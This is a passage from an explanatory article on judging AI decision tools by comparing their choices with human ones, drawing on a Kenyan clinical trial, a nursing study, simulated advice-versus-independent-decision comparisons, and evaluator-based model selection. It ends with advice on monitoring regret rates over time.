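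The trial provides real figures for part of the break-even condition. The language model cost 4 cents per patient and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower with the AI, a net saving of about 11 cents per patient, or $110 per 1,000. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. At the worst end of that range, the saving would cover the extra failure only if that failure cost less than $110. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 4 cents isn't the total cost of owning the system. The trial was also too small to rule out rare severe harm, so it can't show that the AI meets a strict ceiling on such harm.

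A regret rate for the AI alone would have been a poor predictor of these results, because clinicians often didn't fully follow its good advice, which then had little chance to help anyone. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' choice to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 716 cases.

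### Nurses who followed wrong predictions

People can also follow an AI when they shouldn't. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the notes. The researchers call the method joint activity testing because it tests people and AI together, including on cases that the AI gets badly wrong.

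AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account of their study, describes how well participants' concern distinguished emergencies from other cases. It reports that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that participants could no longer tell the two kinds of patient apart, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

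The nurses had handled some of these cases easily on their own, so a shadow study would count them as regrets. In the test, nurses mostly didn't catch the AI's mistakes, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction, so a hospital can't assume that a nurse who sees the patient's data will catch them. The participants were nearly all students and the patients weren't in front of them, so experienced nurses on a ward might do better. The test also doesn't measure how often an AI makes such misleading predictions, which a hospital would need to know to weigh the harm against the benefit.

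An AI's own regret rate doesn't predict how good people's decisions will be when the AI advises them, so an organisation that plans to use an AI as an adviser has to test the advised decisions. The Kenyan clinicians ignored much good advice, the nurses accepted bad advice, and in the Dane County bail trial advice made little difference to how well judges decided.

### Replacing, advising or deciding independently

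A third way to use an AI is to have it and a person decide separately, then ask a second person to settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving people AI advice. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. It paired up answers people had given without AI, so the comparison is a simulation, not a live trial.

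Independent decisions were more accurate than advised ones in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. People who disagreed with the AI usually didn't change their minds. They adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right, whereas a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it in 71%. When the AI was wrong, advised people rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so advised people lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

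The next table applies those percentages to a benefits office where officers are right 85% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each regret rate compares the whole arrangement with one officer deciding alone.

| How the office uses the AI | Accuracy | Regret rate | Improvement rate | Officers per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the officer | 90% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 0 |
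| AI advises the officer | 87.9% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 1 |
| Both decide, and a second officer settles disagreements | 90.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 1.22 |

Independent decisions are the most accurate by a small margin, but they need the most staff. Advice leads to the fewest regrets because officers ignore most of it. Compared with advice, independent decisions add about five improvements and three regrets per 100 claims, so they are better only if the average loss is less than about 1.8 times the average gain. With an average loss of £900 and an average gain of £300, the office would do better with advice, even though it is less accurate.

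The result depends heavily on the second officer. If that officer's errors were unrelated to everyone else's, independent decisions would be 95.2% accurate, with a regret rate of 1.3%. But in the real data, cases that misled the AI often misled people too. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the strongest staff for disagreements. Independent decisions beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person was strong, depending on how good the first person was, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse when the second person was weak.

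Independent decisions are a bad idea where people can barely do the task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Of the seven versions of AI advice with explanations that were tested on this task, three beat independent decisions. Following the AI would have been better than asking a second person who was close to guessing.

The arrangements also differ in what an office can learn later. If the AI replaces the officers, the office stops recording what an officer would have decided, and if the AI advises them, their decisions are no longer independent of it. Only the third arrangement keeps producing the paired decisions needed to measure a regret rate.

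### Choosing among several AIs

An office with offers from several suppliers also has to decide which AI to test or buy. It may rank the AIs with a simulator or a model reviewer because real outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates how much the office can lose by choosing this way, even when the evaluator's scores closely match real outcomes.

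Here "regret" is used in Savage's sense, meaning how far the choice falls short of the best one available, not how it compares with a human's decision. If officers are right 85% of the time and the office picks the best of three AIs that are right 70%, 75% and 80% of the time, the office has zero regret in this sense, even though the AI is right less often than the officers.

In one of Viola's examples, two evaluators score three systems on three tasks, and a team uses the highest-scoring system on each task. Both evaluators' scores correlate at about 0.954 with the real success rates, where 1 is perfect. With the first evaluator, the team uses the best system on two tasks and one that is 20 points worse on the third, an average loss of 6.7 points. With the second, it uses a system 20 points worse than the best on every task. The team would have lost less (16.7 points on average) by ignoring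 the second evaluator and using the best all-round system for every task. An evaluator can get a high correlation largely by scoring easy tasks higher than hard ones, which doesn't help a team choose between systems on the same task.

None of the 51 correlations published in eleven papers on robots was high enough to guarantee a choice within five points of the best on each task. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of up to 14.4 points. These are worst cases, and an evaluator with small random errors will usually lead to a far smaller loss. But a high correlation alone doesn't show that a supplier's evaluator picks the right system. An office could use the evaluator to draw up a shortlist, then measure each shortlisted AI against its officers on real claims.

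### When a rate expires

A new model version needs a new measurement. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" because the results apply to one version of GPT-4o, which newer models had surpassed by the time the trial was published.

Safety figures for different versions of a tool are hard to compare. Penda's staff audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports that a physician panel reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when that version was in use, and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, an audit of 100 random cases would almost certainly have found some, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards. In the 2025 trial, experts judged 4.2% of the second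 version's red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate. The lower figure doesn't show that the tool became safer, because the experts reviewed only red alerts.

A rate can also go out of date while the AI stays the same. If self-employed people made up 30% of claimants instead of 10%, and the rates within each group didn't change, the overall regret rate would rise from 6% to 10.2% and the improvement rate would fall from 11% to 9.7%. The AI would then do worse than the officers more often than it did better. The office can redo this calculation whenever its mix of claims changes, but only for the kinds of claim that the study measured separately.

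Human accuracy may also fall. Officers who rarely decide claims will get out of practice, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on an AI could erode clinicians' skills. Suppose officers' accuracy falls from 85% to 70% while the AI's stays at 90%, with independent errors. The regret rate falls from 8.5% to 7%, and the improvement rate doubles from 13.5% to 27%. The AI looks much more valuable, but only because the officers have become less accurate. If the software then fails for a week, officers who are right 70% of the time will decide the claims without it.

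To notice this, the office should keep the original accuracy figures and continue to have officers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's output. Sampling 100 claims a month would also give the officers some practice. One month's sample would reveal only a large change, since a regret rate of 6% in 100 claims has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A year of samples would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points, if the supplier did not change the model during that time.
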